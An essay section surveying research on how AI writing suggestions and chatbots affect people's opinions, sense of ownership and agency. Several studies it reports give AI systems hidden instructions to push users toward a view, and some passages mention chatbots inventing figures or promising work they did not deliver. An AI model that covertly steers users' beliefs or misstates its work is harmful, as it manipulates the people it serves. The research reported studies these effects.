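A suggested sentence can introduce a point the writer had not considered. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggested completions from a GPT-3 program with hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Separate judges then rated the opinion in each sentence, without relying on what the writers said they believed.

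People with the positive program were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical program had a similar effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 to 1, each program moved the average opinion in the text by about 0.29. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Convenience may explain part of the effect, but people chose how long to spend, and those who took longer may have had firmer views.

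Bhat and colleagues later analysed the topics in 1,291 of these sessions. The positive program led people to write more about global connections, and the critical one led them to write more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. When a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the text were almost four times as high. If 20 percent of people would have raised a topic anyway, about 50 percent would raise it after seeing a suggestion. In the words that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20 percent to about 29 percent.

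These odds probably overstate the program's influence. It continued the text people had begun, so someone already writing about addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. The differences between the positive and critical groups are better evidence of influence, because Jakesch and colleagues assigned people to the programs at random.

The writers took about 31 percent of their text from the program but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, partly because they had to read and judge its suggestions.

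If many people use the same program, their texts can become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English, about a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival and a request for two weeks' leave. Just over half received completions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The model's most common suggestions included pizza, sushi and Christmas, although the researchers had not told it to favour American examples.

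When they were given suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. They sometimes named Western foods and described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. Naming pizza instead of an Indian dish changes the content, while describing an Indian festival in generic terms mainly changes the wording, but neither requires writers to change their beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a writer who plans to name the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan as a favourite celebrity but accepts the suggestion of Sylvester Stallone.

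Homogenisation also depends on the model. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender stereotypes in suggested text, cites earlier work in which the similarity of the essays depended on how varied the model's suggestions were.

### When the writer's own view changes

After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether social media was good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35 percent said yes, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the positive program. The critical program shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. The programs shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations and the written texts by about 0.5, so they changed what people wrote more than what they said they believed.

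Few people noticed that the program's suggestions were slanted. Only 10 percent of those who agreed with the slant found the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed.

In two experiments with more than 2,500 people, published in March 2026, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested completions on other issues, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended almost half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position those suggestions favoured than people who saw none. A disclaimer like those in commercial chatbots didn't protect them.

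The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions, a group that Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, puts at about 30 percent. The second experiment, with 1,097 people, recorded participants' views weeks before the task, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memories of their earlier views. Jakesch and colleagues asked about earlier views only after the task.

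One possible explanation is that people infer their opinions from what they have just written. This could apply to those who accepted the suggestions, but not to those who ignored them. Reading new arguments doesn't fully explain the effect either, because a static list of arguments had less effect than suggestions that appeared during writing. Bhat and colleagues propose that people partly persuade themselves when they add their own reasons and examples to an idea from the program.

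Much of this evidence comes from overlapping research teams. Naaman worked on all four of these studies of sentence completions, and Bhat and colleagues reused Jakesch and colleagues' data. The experiments on belief also used deliberately biased programs, so they are better evidence of what a biased program can do than of what an ordinary one does.

How long an effect lasts depends on its type. Changes to the wording and content of a lawyer's letter remain for as long as anyone relies on it, even if the lawyer later changes her mind. These experiments give little evidence that people keep writing differently once the suggestions stop. Jakesch and colleagues measured belief in the same session as the writing, so the change they found may have lasted only minutes.

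### Full drafts

*When Stereotypes GTG* cites research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced people's opinions more than shorter ones did. Experiments with sentence completions may therefore understate how much a full draft can influence opinions.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that more closely resembles the lawyer's approval queue. Its 18 participants were clinicians, most of them still in medical school, who had to mark every clinical term in doctors' notes and match it to one of more than 400,000 concepts. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or medical student. In the first stage, the clinicians found all the terms themselves. In the second, most of them received notes in which a program had already marked and labelled about three quarters of the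 terms.

The clinicians were fairly good at correcting wrong labels: when the program had marked the right term but mislabeled it, the median clinician left the label unchanged only 17 percent of the time. They were worse at finding terms the program had missed. They marked a median of 58 percent of those terms, compared with 74 percent for clinicians who started from unmarked notes. On average, clinicians with pre-marked notes found 12 percent fewer such terms than they had in the first stage, while those with unmarked notes found 4 percent more.

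The participants did not notice the change. Everyone given pre-marked notes said the marks made it easier to find the remaining terms. One clinician, who had gone from finding 63 percent of those terms to 37 percent, wrote, "I made sure to double check if there were parts that were not annotated." People who had been more accurate in the first stage were not protected from the decline.

The pre-marked notes still helped overall. If the program marks 76 of the 100 terms in a note, a rough estimate from the reported medians is that clinicians would miss about 11 terms with the marks and 15 without them. But about 10 of the 11 would be terms the program also missed, compared with 6 of the 15. A draft can therefore make a document more complete while making people less likely to fill the gaps the machine left. For the lawyer, the service charge could be one of those gaps.

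The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison group in the second stage had only three people and mistakes had no consequences for patients. The experiment also tested labels rather than prose. Some evidence suggests that experts adopt a machine's phrasing too. Levy and colleagues cite a study in which professional translators said they conformed to suggested wording even when it did not match their usual style.

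A draft may also give readers a false impression of a writer whose views have not changed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats this separately from whether the text itself has changed. If the program adds a cautious phrase to a lawyer's advice, for example, the client may think she is unsure of it.

### Writers who resist, and eight weeks of covert argument

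Many writers ignore suggestions. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the people who had a writing program accepted nothing from it. Agarwal and colleagues' participants accepted only 12.3 percent of the suggestions they saw and dismissed most of the rest within half a second, perhaps without reading them properly. Both the Indian and the American participants reworked at least one suggestion in about six out of ten texts.

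Rejecting a suggestion does not always remove its influence. One participant in a study by Bhat and colleagues disliked the program's positive arguments and wrote against them, so the program still helped set the topic. Another typed quickly to stop suggestions from appearing. Naaman described to Science News a similar precaution of writing down one's own thoughts before asking AI for help.

The strongest evidence that a biased program may have little effect comes from a study of conversation, not drafting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 American voters use a general-purpose chatbot they had built for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was meant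 to raise the subject only where relevant, and at most once per conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by about 1 point after the covert argument, which was too small to distinguish from no effect.

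Basic income seldom came up with the covert chatbot. Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and suggested discussion topics partway through, but 40 percent of the people with that chatbot still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the chatbot had no effect on them, the average shift among the others was about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A few passing remarks seem to persuade much less than a discussion devoted to the subject.

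A smaller test in the same project is easier to compare with the writing experiments. Before the main treatment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, close to the shift Jakesch and colleagues found on the same subject. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.101. This suggests that a changed belief can outlast the session, although the evidence again comes from conversation rather than writing.

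The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' study was limited by how few openings it had to influence participants. A drafting program would not have this limit, because its users choose the subject and it writes about that subject every time. A lawyer who asks for a letter about a lease, for example, will get the program's view of that lease.

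## Selecting and editing as expert work

The experiments on suggested text found that people who edit a machine's draft often keep its ideas, but their part of the work may still take skill. Sarkar (2023), a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that AI shifts knowledge work from producing material to "critical integration", and that people do creative work when they direct, judge and adapt what a machine produces. Sarkar was answering critics who regard the output of generative AI as little more than plagiarism or collage.

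### How creativity moves

Sarkar's argument starts from the history of copying. Medieval readers were more likely than we are to see a hand-copied text as different from its original, because a scribe had put skilled labour into it. Printing made copies cheap, and people came to treat them all as the same book. Sarkar cautiously suggests that, more generally, when a machine takes over part of a craft, the craft's community stops regarding that part as creative and looks for human value in what remains.

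Communities may resist such a change. Japan's manga community had long accepted fan art that reused copyrighted characters, but in October 2022 people who used AI to imitate well-known manga artists met fierce opposition, including death threats. Sarkar attributes the difference to the labour that copying by hand takes, which copying with AI does not require in the same way.

As the cost of producing a text or image falls towards zero, Sarkar expects people to put their creative effort into the steps around production: choosing where to use the machine, framing the task in a prompt, checking the result and fitting it into their work. Some writers call this a sandwich, with the machine's output between a person's prompt and edits. Sarkar's term also covers slower changes to a whole way of working. A lawyer who has twice found that a draft failed to account for a disputed payment might start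 listing disputed sums in her instructions, or stop using the program for such leases.

### Writers, artists and programmers

Sarkar draws on three studies of people using AI. In the first, by Singh and colleagues, a program offered fiction writers text, images and music while they worked. The writers made what the researchers called "integrative leaps", interpreting a suggestion and working it into the story. They used some suggestions unchanged and took only a hint from others. They credited the program with creativity but still felt that the text was theirs, and one said, "I was the one who developed the story."

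The visual artists Ploin and colleagues studied had taken on new activities: learning how AI models work, choosing and combining models, building datasets, training models and curating the results. One artist called the model "entirely more creative than a human", but thought its pictures of petals needed a person to give them meaning for a particular time and culture.

In the third study, Sarkar and other researchers examined programmers' reports of working with AI. Programmers spent less effort working out and typing the exact code, and more effort breaking a request down to the right level of detail, judging when the AI was likely to help, and debugging code they had not written.

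These studies are good evidence that new kinds of skilled work appear when a machine takes over production. They are weaker evidence about decision authority, because people can feel ownership while losing influence. Bhat and colleagues' participants felt in control even though a program supplied many of their ideas. The three groups also had more freedom than a lawyer with an approval queue. An artist who builds a dataset and trains a model on it shapes everything the model can produce. The lawyer has not decided when to use the program or what to ask of it, so she can only assess its output.

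Sarkar's best-known example of creative selection is the urinal that Marcel Duchamp signed and submitted to an exhibition in 1917. Duchamp called such works readymades and said that an ordinary object could become art "by the mere choice of an artist". Sarkar sees a modern version in people who gain standing online by choosing what to share.

The comparison fits the lawyer only partly. Duchamp could pick any object and decide what to present it as, whereas the lawyer picks from the drafts she receives. Her draft also has to be correct, unlike a readymade. If every draft misreads the lease, her client loses money however carefully she chooses.

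### Measuring a choice in bits

Information theory offers a rough way to measure how much a person decides by choosing. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among *N* equally likely outputs carries log₂ *N* bits, so picking one of four equally likely drafts carries 2 bits.

If some choices are more likely than others, we weight each by its probability *p*:

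average information = the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the choices

Suppose a lawyer approves 97 letters out of 100, the rate at which users of Anthropic's coding agent approved single actions. Each approval is easy to predict, so it carries about 0.04 bits of information. A rejection carries about 5.1 bits but is rare. The average is 0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06, or about 0.19 bits per letter.

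The table compares this with other ways of working. The figures for framing and editing are illustrative.

| What the lawyer does | Assumption | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Approves or rejects a letter | She approves 97% | 0.19 |
| Approves or rejects a plan | She approves 61%, as users of the coding agent did | 0.96 |
| Picks one of four drafts | She takes the first 90% of the time | 0.63 |
| Picks one of four drafts | All four are equally likely | 2 |
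| Frames the task | Her instructions settle 10 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions | 10 |
| Edits line by line | She changes each of 40 sentences with a probability of 20%, to one of 16 equally likely wordings | 61 |

In line-by-line editing, choosing which sentences to change carries about 29 bits of information, and rewording them carries another 32. Even this modest amount of editing carries some 300 times as much information as a routine approval. Sarkar's thesis therefore looks much stronger for people who frame and edit than for people who only approve.

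Framing involves fewer bits than editing in this example, but they can matter more. Whether the letter should deal with the withheld service charge is one yes-or-no decision, but it may affect the client more than all eight rewritten sentences. Framing also comes before the draft, so the draft cannot influence it.

Another weakness of the measure is that it counts careless choices as well as careful ones. A lawyer who picks one of four drafts at random also settles 2 bits. To measure her judgement, we have to work out how much we learn about the letter from her decision. If 5 percent of letters are faulty, and a lawyer rejects 60 percent of the faulty ones and 10 percent of the sound ones, her decisions carry about 0.54 bits each, but only 0.05 of those bits are information about whether the letter is faulty. A perfect reviewer's decisions would carry 0.29 bits each, all of them about whether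 the letter is faulty.

### Can information measure creativity?

Sarkar would object to using such a measure for creativity. In Sarkar's view, creativity can lie in the process of making something, in the author's intention or in a reader's interpretation, and communities decide which of these counts. Sarkar is answering the idea that creativity is an information-theoretic property of an object, so that we could judge a text's creativity partly by how unpredictable it is. This idea combines the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's definition of a creative idea as surprising, novel and valuable with Alan Blackwell's point that information theory can quantify surprise.

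One of Sarkar's examples is a story by Borges in which a modern writer, Pierre Menard, produces passages identical to parts of *Don Quixote*. Although the two texts contain the same information, the narrator finds Menard's version far richer because a different man wrote it in a different century. Sarkar also mentions Brueghel the Younger, who made a career of copying his father's designs. Modern critics call the son unoriginal, but he was respected in his own day.

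The bits in the table describe a person's choice rather than a finished object, so the objection doesn't apply to them directly. But it does show that they leave out how the person made the choice. If one lawyer studies the lease for an hour before approving a letter and another approves the same letter unread, both clicks carry the same number of bits, even though only the first lawyer has exercised any judgement.

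The measure is more useful for decision authority than for creativity, because it puts an upper bound on what a person can bring about by choosing. Someone who can only pick one of four drafts has only four possible letters. A community may decide to recognise that choice as creative, and a court may have to decide whether it qualifies for copyright, but neither decision increases the number of letters the person could have produced.

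### An algorithm whose main ideas came from a machine

A recent case in computer science shows how much skill can go into work on a machine's output. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. The problem is to connect every point in a network using links with the lowest total weight. Their algorithm always takes time proportional to the number of links and makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan reached linear time on average with an algorithm that makes random choices, and in 2000 Bernard Chazelle came very close to linear time without random choices.

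The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the paper in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the paper's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

To verify the result, they had to prove that the algorithm always finds the cheapest network and never takes more steps than a fixed multiple of the number of links. Tests on examples cannot prove this, because the claim covers every possible network. Speed can be hard to determine even for people who understand an algorithm completely. In *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm*, Pettie and Ramachandran (1999) presented a fairly simple algorithm and proved that no other could be faster by more than a constant factor. But they could not say how fast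 it was, because its running time depends on the smallest number of cost comparisons needed to solve the problem, which nobody knew.

A specialist can also see that if the new algorithm needs only a linear number of comparisons, Pettie and Ramachandran's 1999 algorithm must also run in linear time, although nobody could show this when they published it.

Simplifying a proof requires knowing which steps the conclusion depends on and which known results could replace a long argument. Each change can introduce an error, so whoever makes it has to verify the proof again. Clarifying the proof requires knowing what other specialists already understand, where they are likely to get lost, and how the ideas relate to earlier work. All of this takes years of training in the field, which supports Sarkar's view that expertise can survive in the work of assessing and integrating.

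The case is less helpful as a guide to other professions. The problem had already been stated exactly and everyone in the field knew it was important, so little framing remained. A specialist can also check a proof step by step from what is on the page, whereas checking a lawyer's letter requires facts outside the text, such as what the client said on the phone. Software can already check proofs written in a formal language, so people may not keep the work of verification either.

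### Is judgement itself being automated?

Sarkar raised a similar doubt about his own thesis, writing that critical integration might be "merely a stepping stone" if later technology needs less and less human involvement. Knowledge work by hand could then become mostly recreation or class activism. He compared the present with the first decades of printing, when some people bought printed books and had scribes copy them. If the general pattern he described holds, and communities value whatever machines have not taken over, they would have to find something else to value once machines could assess and choose.

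Two tests from 2026 give different impressions of how far this has gone. Both concern "research taste", a researcher's judgement about what is worth doing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part of it that concerns experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The person or model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote the code and reported the results, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours.

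Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. They compared how much chip time people and models needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and a model used 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $9,123 on average for an expert, including salary, and $282 for the model. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results had doubled only about every 15 months.

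The models did not match the experts in everything. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Neither the models nor the experts produced a solution with a wholly new component.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them, a task that closely resembles curation.

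At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements came from different expectations about what would work (23 percent) or different views of what makes a proposal valuable (21 percent), but in 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. Agreement was 68 percent among revised judgements that a researcher was strongly confident in.

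For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60 percent of the time, and the others were close to chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two scored near chance and one scored below it.

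With so few pairs, a model's score could be off by about 10 points in either direction. When both proposals answered the same question, the models also gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18. A better prompt or better training might correct this bias fairly quickly.

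TasteVal and TASTE differ in what counts as a right answer. In TasteVal, a choice of experiment is right if the experiment raises the score. Whoever chose it sees the result and can try something else, so a poor choice wastes some chip time. In TASTE, the model gives one verdict on work that nobody has carried out, and the right answer is what experienced researchers prefer. A model could disagree with them and still be right about which project would succeed. The model's low score shows that it cannot yet stand in for the researchers' opinion. That opinion can itself be uncertain, since the researchers disagreed with each other early on.

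Feedback probably explains part of the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn ran four of their problems without telling the models their scores or how the scoring worked. The efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, to 0.54 times the experts' level for the better one. This comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the scores. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance. TasteVal gives every participant a fixed problem, so it does not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

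Results from other tests differ on which part of this judgement is hardest to automate. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. It found nearly the reverse, as the models identified the directions that researchers were pursuing but rarely their concrete approaches.

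The expert reviewers in *IdeaTaste*, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This gives little support to the explanation that a model scores badly on such a comparison because it had good ideas that nobody else had thought of.

Most professional judgement gets less feedback than an experiment does. A lawyer may learn that her letter was wrong only months later, if at all. Her choice among drafts is therefore closer to TASTE than to TasteVal, although she can check each draft against the lease. For now, she would probably find much to correct in the drafts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

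## Feeling in control and being in control

A lawyer who edits a machine's draft may feel that the finished letter is hers or the program's, but we can't tell from either feeling how much of it she decided. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Some researchers think that losing this feeling is one reason operators struggle to retake control when automation fails, according to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*.

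The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people to rate it. A less direct way uses an illusion called intentional binding, in which people judge a button press and its result as closer together in time when they press voluntarily than when the same movement is involuntary.

### One trial in a flight simulator

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures with 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. In one trial, the participant watches her simulated aircraft follow its planned path. Another aircraft appears in the way, and the program circles it in red. She decides on a new heading, sets it with a scroll wheel and presses a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirm the command. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message shows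 whether she has resolved the conflict. She then estimates the delay between her press and the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

Participants completed nine trials at each of four levels of automation. At the lowest level, they did everything described above. At the second, the computer chose the heading. At the third, it also set the heading, so they had only the button to press. At the highest level, they just watched and timed the delay from the green light. After each set of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

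The more the computer did, the longer the delays seemed and the less people felt they had caused the manoeuvre. At three of the four levels they pressed the same button, so the difference must have come from what they did before pressing it. A lawyer who clicks "send" may likewise feel more or less in control depending on what she did beforehand.

Researchers disagree about what binding measures. Berberian and colleagues treat it as a measure of the sense of agency. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the same result as also showing a weaker perception that the action caused its effect. A person can believe that a command turned the aircraft without feeling that she turned it herself. The command turned the aircraft at every level of automation, so it is hard to see why binding would weaken if it reflected only a belief about causes. But there are other possible explanations.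 People who had just chosen and set a heading may have paid less attention to time, and at the highest level participants timed the delay from a light instead of their own press. Automation also made no significant difference at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues suggest that this is because binding occurs only within a window of time that depends on the task.

They also found that the two measures agreed closely, with an average correlation of −0.84 between time estimates and ratings. This is weaker support than it seems, because each person's correlation rests on only four points, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly even if they measure different things.

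Other experiments suggest how delegation might feel. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, people had a stronger sense of agency when they had more options, and a weaker one when they followed or gave orders. A lawyer who tells a program to write a letter is in some ways like the person giving orders, so she may feel less agency than if she had written it herself, even if she decided what it should say.

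### Whose postcard is it?

Binding occurs over seconds, while a letter about a lease may take months to have an effect. Research on generated text therefore relies on ratings, often of "psychological ownership", the feeling that something is one's own, whoever legally owns it.

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people in July 2022 to produce four postcards from New York and publish them on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, changed up to 30 words in an AI draft for another, chose from three AI drafts for another, and received a finished AI text for the other. They then rated who each text should belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI".

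People felt much less ownership of the postcards from all three AI methods than of those they wrote themselves. They felt more in control when they edited a text than when they chose or received one, but ownership did not differ significantly among the three AI methods. With 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Most people put their own names on the AI postcards even though they felt little ownership of them. When they filled in the author field, at most seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for any one method. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. In a second study, 96 people chose authors from a menu that included the AI, and 71 of them credited it. The form of the question therefore seems to matter a good deal, although the two studies also differed in other ways. The same people credited a supposed human ghostwriter called Sasha slightly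 more often (79 of 96), though they felt less ownership of texts they believed Sasha had written. Postcards about an imaginary trip are low-stakes, so the results may not apply to a letter of advice.

### Can effort restore ownership?

If ownership comes from investing thought in a text, a longer prompt might restore some of it. Joshi and Vogel (2024) tested this in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, using stories of 150 to 200 words. Participants rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 7.

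| What the participant wrote | Experiment 1 (31 people) | Experiment 2 (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| A prompt of 175–200 words | | 4.70 |
| A prompt of 200–250 words | | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Longer prompts increased writers' sense of ownership until the prompts were about as long as the story itself. Ownership then levelled off well below that of people writing alone.

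In a later experiment with 29 people, Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made short prompts tiresome to submit. Anyone who wrote fewer than 150 words had to either hold down the button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down up to 225 times, depending on the version. The median prompt grew from 15 words with an ordinary button to 35 with the held button and 49 with the slider. Median ownership, now on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from about 28 to 41 with the held button and 48 with the slider. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain part of the rise.

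One participant said that moving a slider, which adds nothing to a story, gave "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". Participants' sense of ownership was more closely related to mental demand than to prompt length. When the program also suggested details to add, prompts in the two tiresome versions grew to about 150 words, but ownership did not reliably increase further.

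Revising the output has not clearly helped either. In *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026), 300 people each got a small app to help them walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. AI generated the apps for four of the five groups, and two of those groups could ask for revisions. Being able to revise had no detectable effect on people's sense of ownership, and people who revised more felt less ownership, possibly because those who disliked their app had more reason to keep changing it. People did feel more ownership of apps that drew on their stated interests than of apps that used neither interests nor revisions.

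Who writes the first draft may affect people's sense of ownership more than how much they edit. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of people writing supportive messages to others online, participants kept a stronger sense of ownership when they wrote first and the AI helped them revise than when they edited what the AI had written.

Feeling in control can affect what people do later. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of goals that an AI wrote for them, and those who felt less ownership were less likely to have acted on their goals two weeks later. Ownership statistically accounted for about a third of the difference in action between AI-written and self-written goals, though this does not prove that it caused the difference.

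### When feeling and fact separate

People can feel in control while the machine decides. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, call one version of this "illusory agency", and give the example of pedestrian crossing and lift buttons that do nothing. They cite a study in which social media users were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They would accept non-working controls only in low-stakes settings where users also have real ones.

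Writing tools can have a similar effect without any deception. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, gave 176 people an editor that suggested one sentence at a time, and only when asked. Their sense of ownership was still 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale than for an email written without AI, although the email was also a different task. Suggestions that imitated the writer's own style restored about 0.43 points, even though people who received them used about five percentage points more of the AI's text and so wrote a smaller share of the words themselves.

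People can also have control without feeling that they do. Some of Joshi and Vogel's participants decided most of a story's plot in their prompts, and one noticed that the AI returned "a story that is almost the same as mine". They still felt less ownership than when they wrote alone. In a law firm, a partner who writes the drafting program's standing instructions may influence thousands of letters without feeling that any of them is hers.

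A firm that surveys its lawyers about how much control they feel could therefore keep the wrong tool. Adenuga and Dodge say more generally that self-reports measure only perceived agency, and that nobody has a direct measure of a user's actual agency.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Conversation records offer some evidence of what people hand over to AI, however they feel about it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they published the study. The study counts people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

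A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for each kind of distortion. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, regularly asking what to do is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe. The researchers also checked separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret.

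| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018% |
| Signs of actually distorted value judgements | None found |

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. In the cases of distorted action, people had typically sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and then regretted it because the words did not feel like their own.

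The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because many people who regret a message never return to tell the chatbot. But the model's errors could also push the figures up. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent. The published check on the ratings does not rule this out. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a rater who always answered "mild" on the four-level scale would be within one level of everything except "severe".

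To see whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Only conversations with signs of actually distorted values or actions scored below average, partly because regret counted as one of the signs. The high rating for false beliefs is more worrying, because people who do not know that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to complain.

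### Why people keep using chatbots that fail them

Users' own accounts are more favourable in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026). This Google-funded study followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025, using video diaries and interviews of about two hours in homes and offices. Most participants believed that AI had made them more capable. They described finishing tasks faster, thinking more clearly, and managing emotions and relationships better. Fewer felt better able to deal with large institutions.

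These gains mattered more to them than errors did. A chatbot promised an investor presentation to a business owner, whom the researchers call Rhonda, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student who had received an invented figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

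People with unstable lives reported the largest gains, and they also used chatbots for the most sensitive matters. One of them, Angela, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from friends and family. She credited AI with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. The Anthropic researchers found that signs of disempowerment were more common among vulnerable users, so the people who feel they gain most may also be among those most at risk. An interviewer could see Angela's conversations as a recovery of agency, while a classifier could flag them as handing over her judgement. Neither method establishes whether, on reflection, she would have wanted to leave her partner.

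Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived. They also recruited people who already used AI every day, so their sample left out anyone who had tried it and stopped.

### Willing delegation

Angela chose to ask for help, just as a lawyer chooses to hand over routine letters. Whether such a choice reduces a person's agency depends partly on whether agency is about outcomes or capacities.

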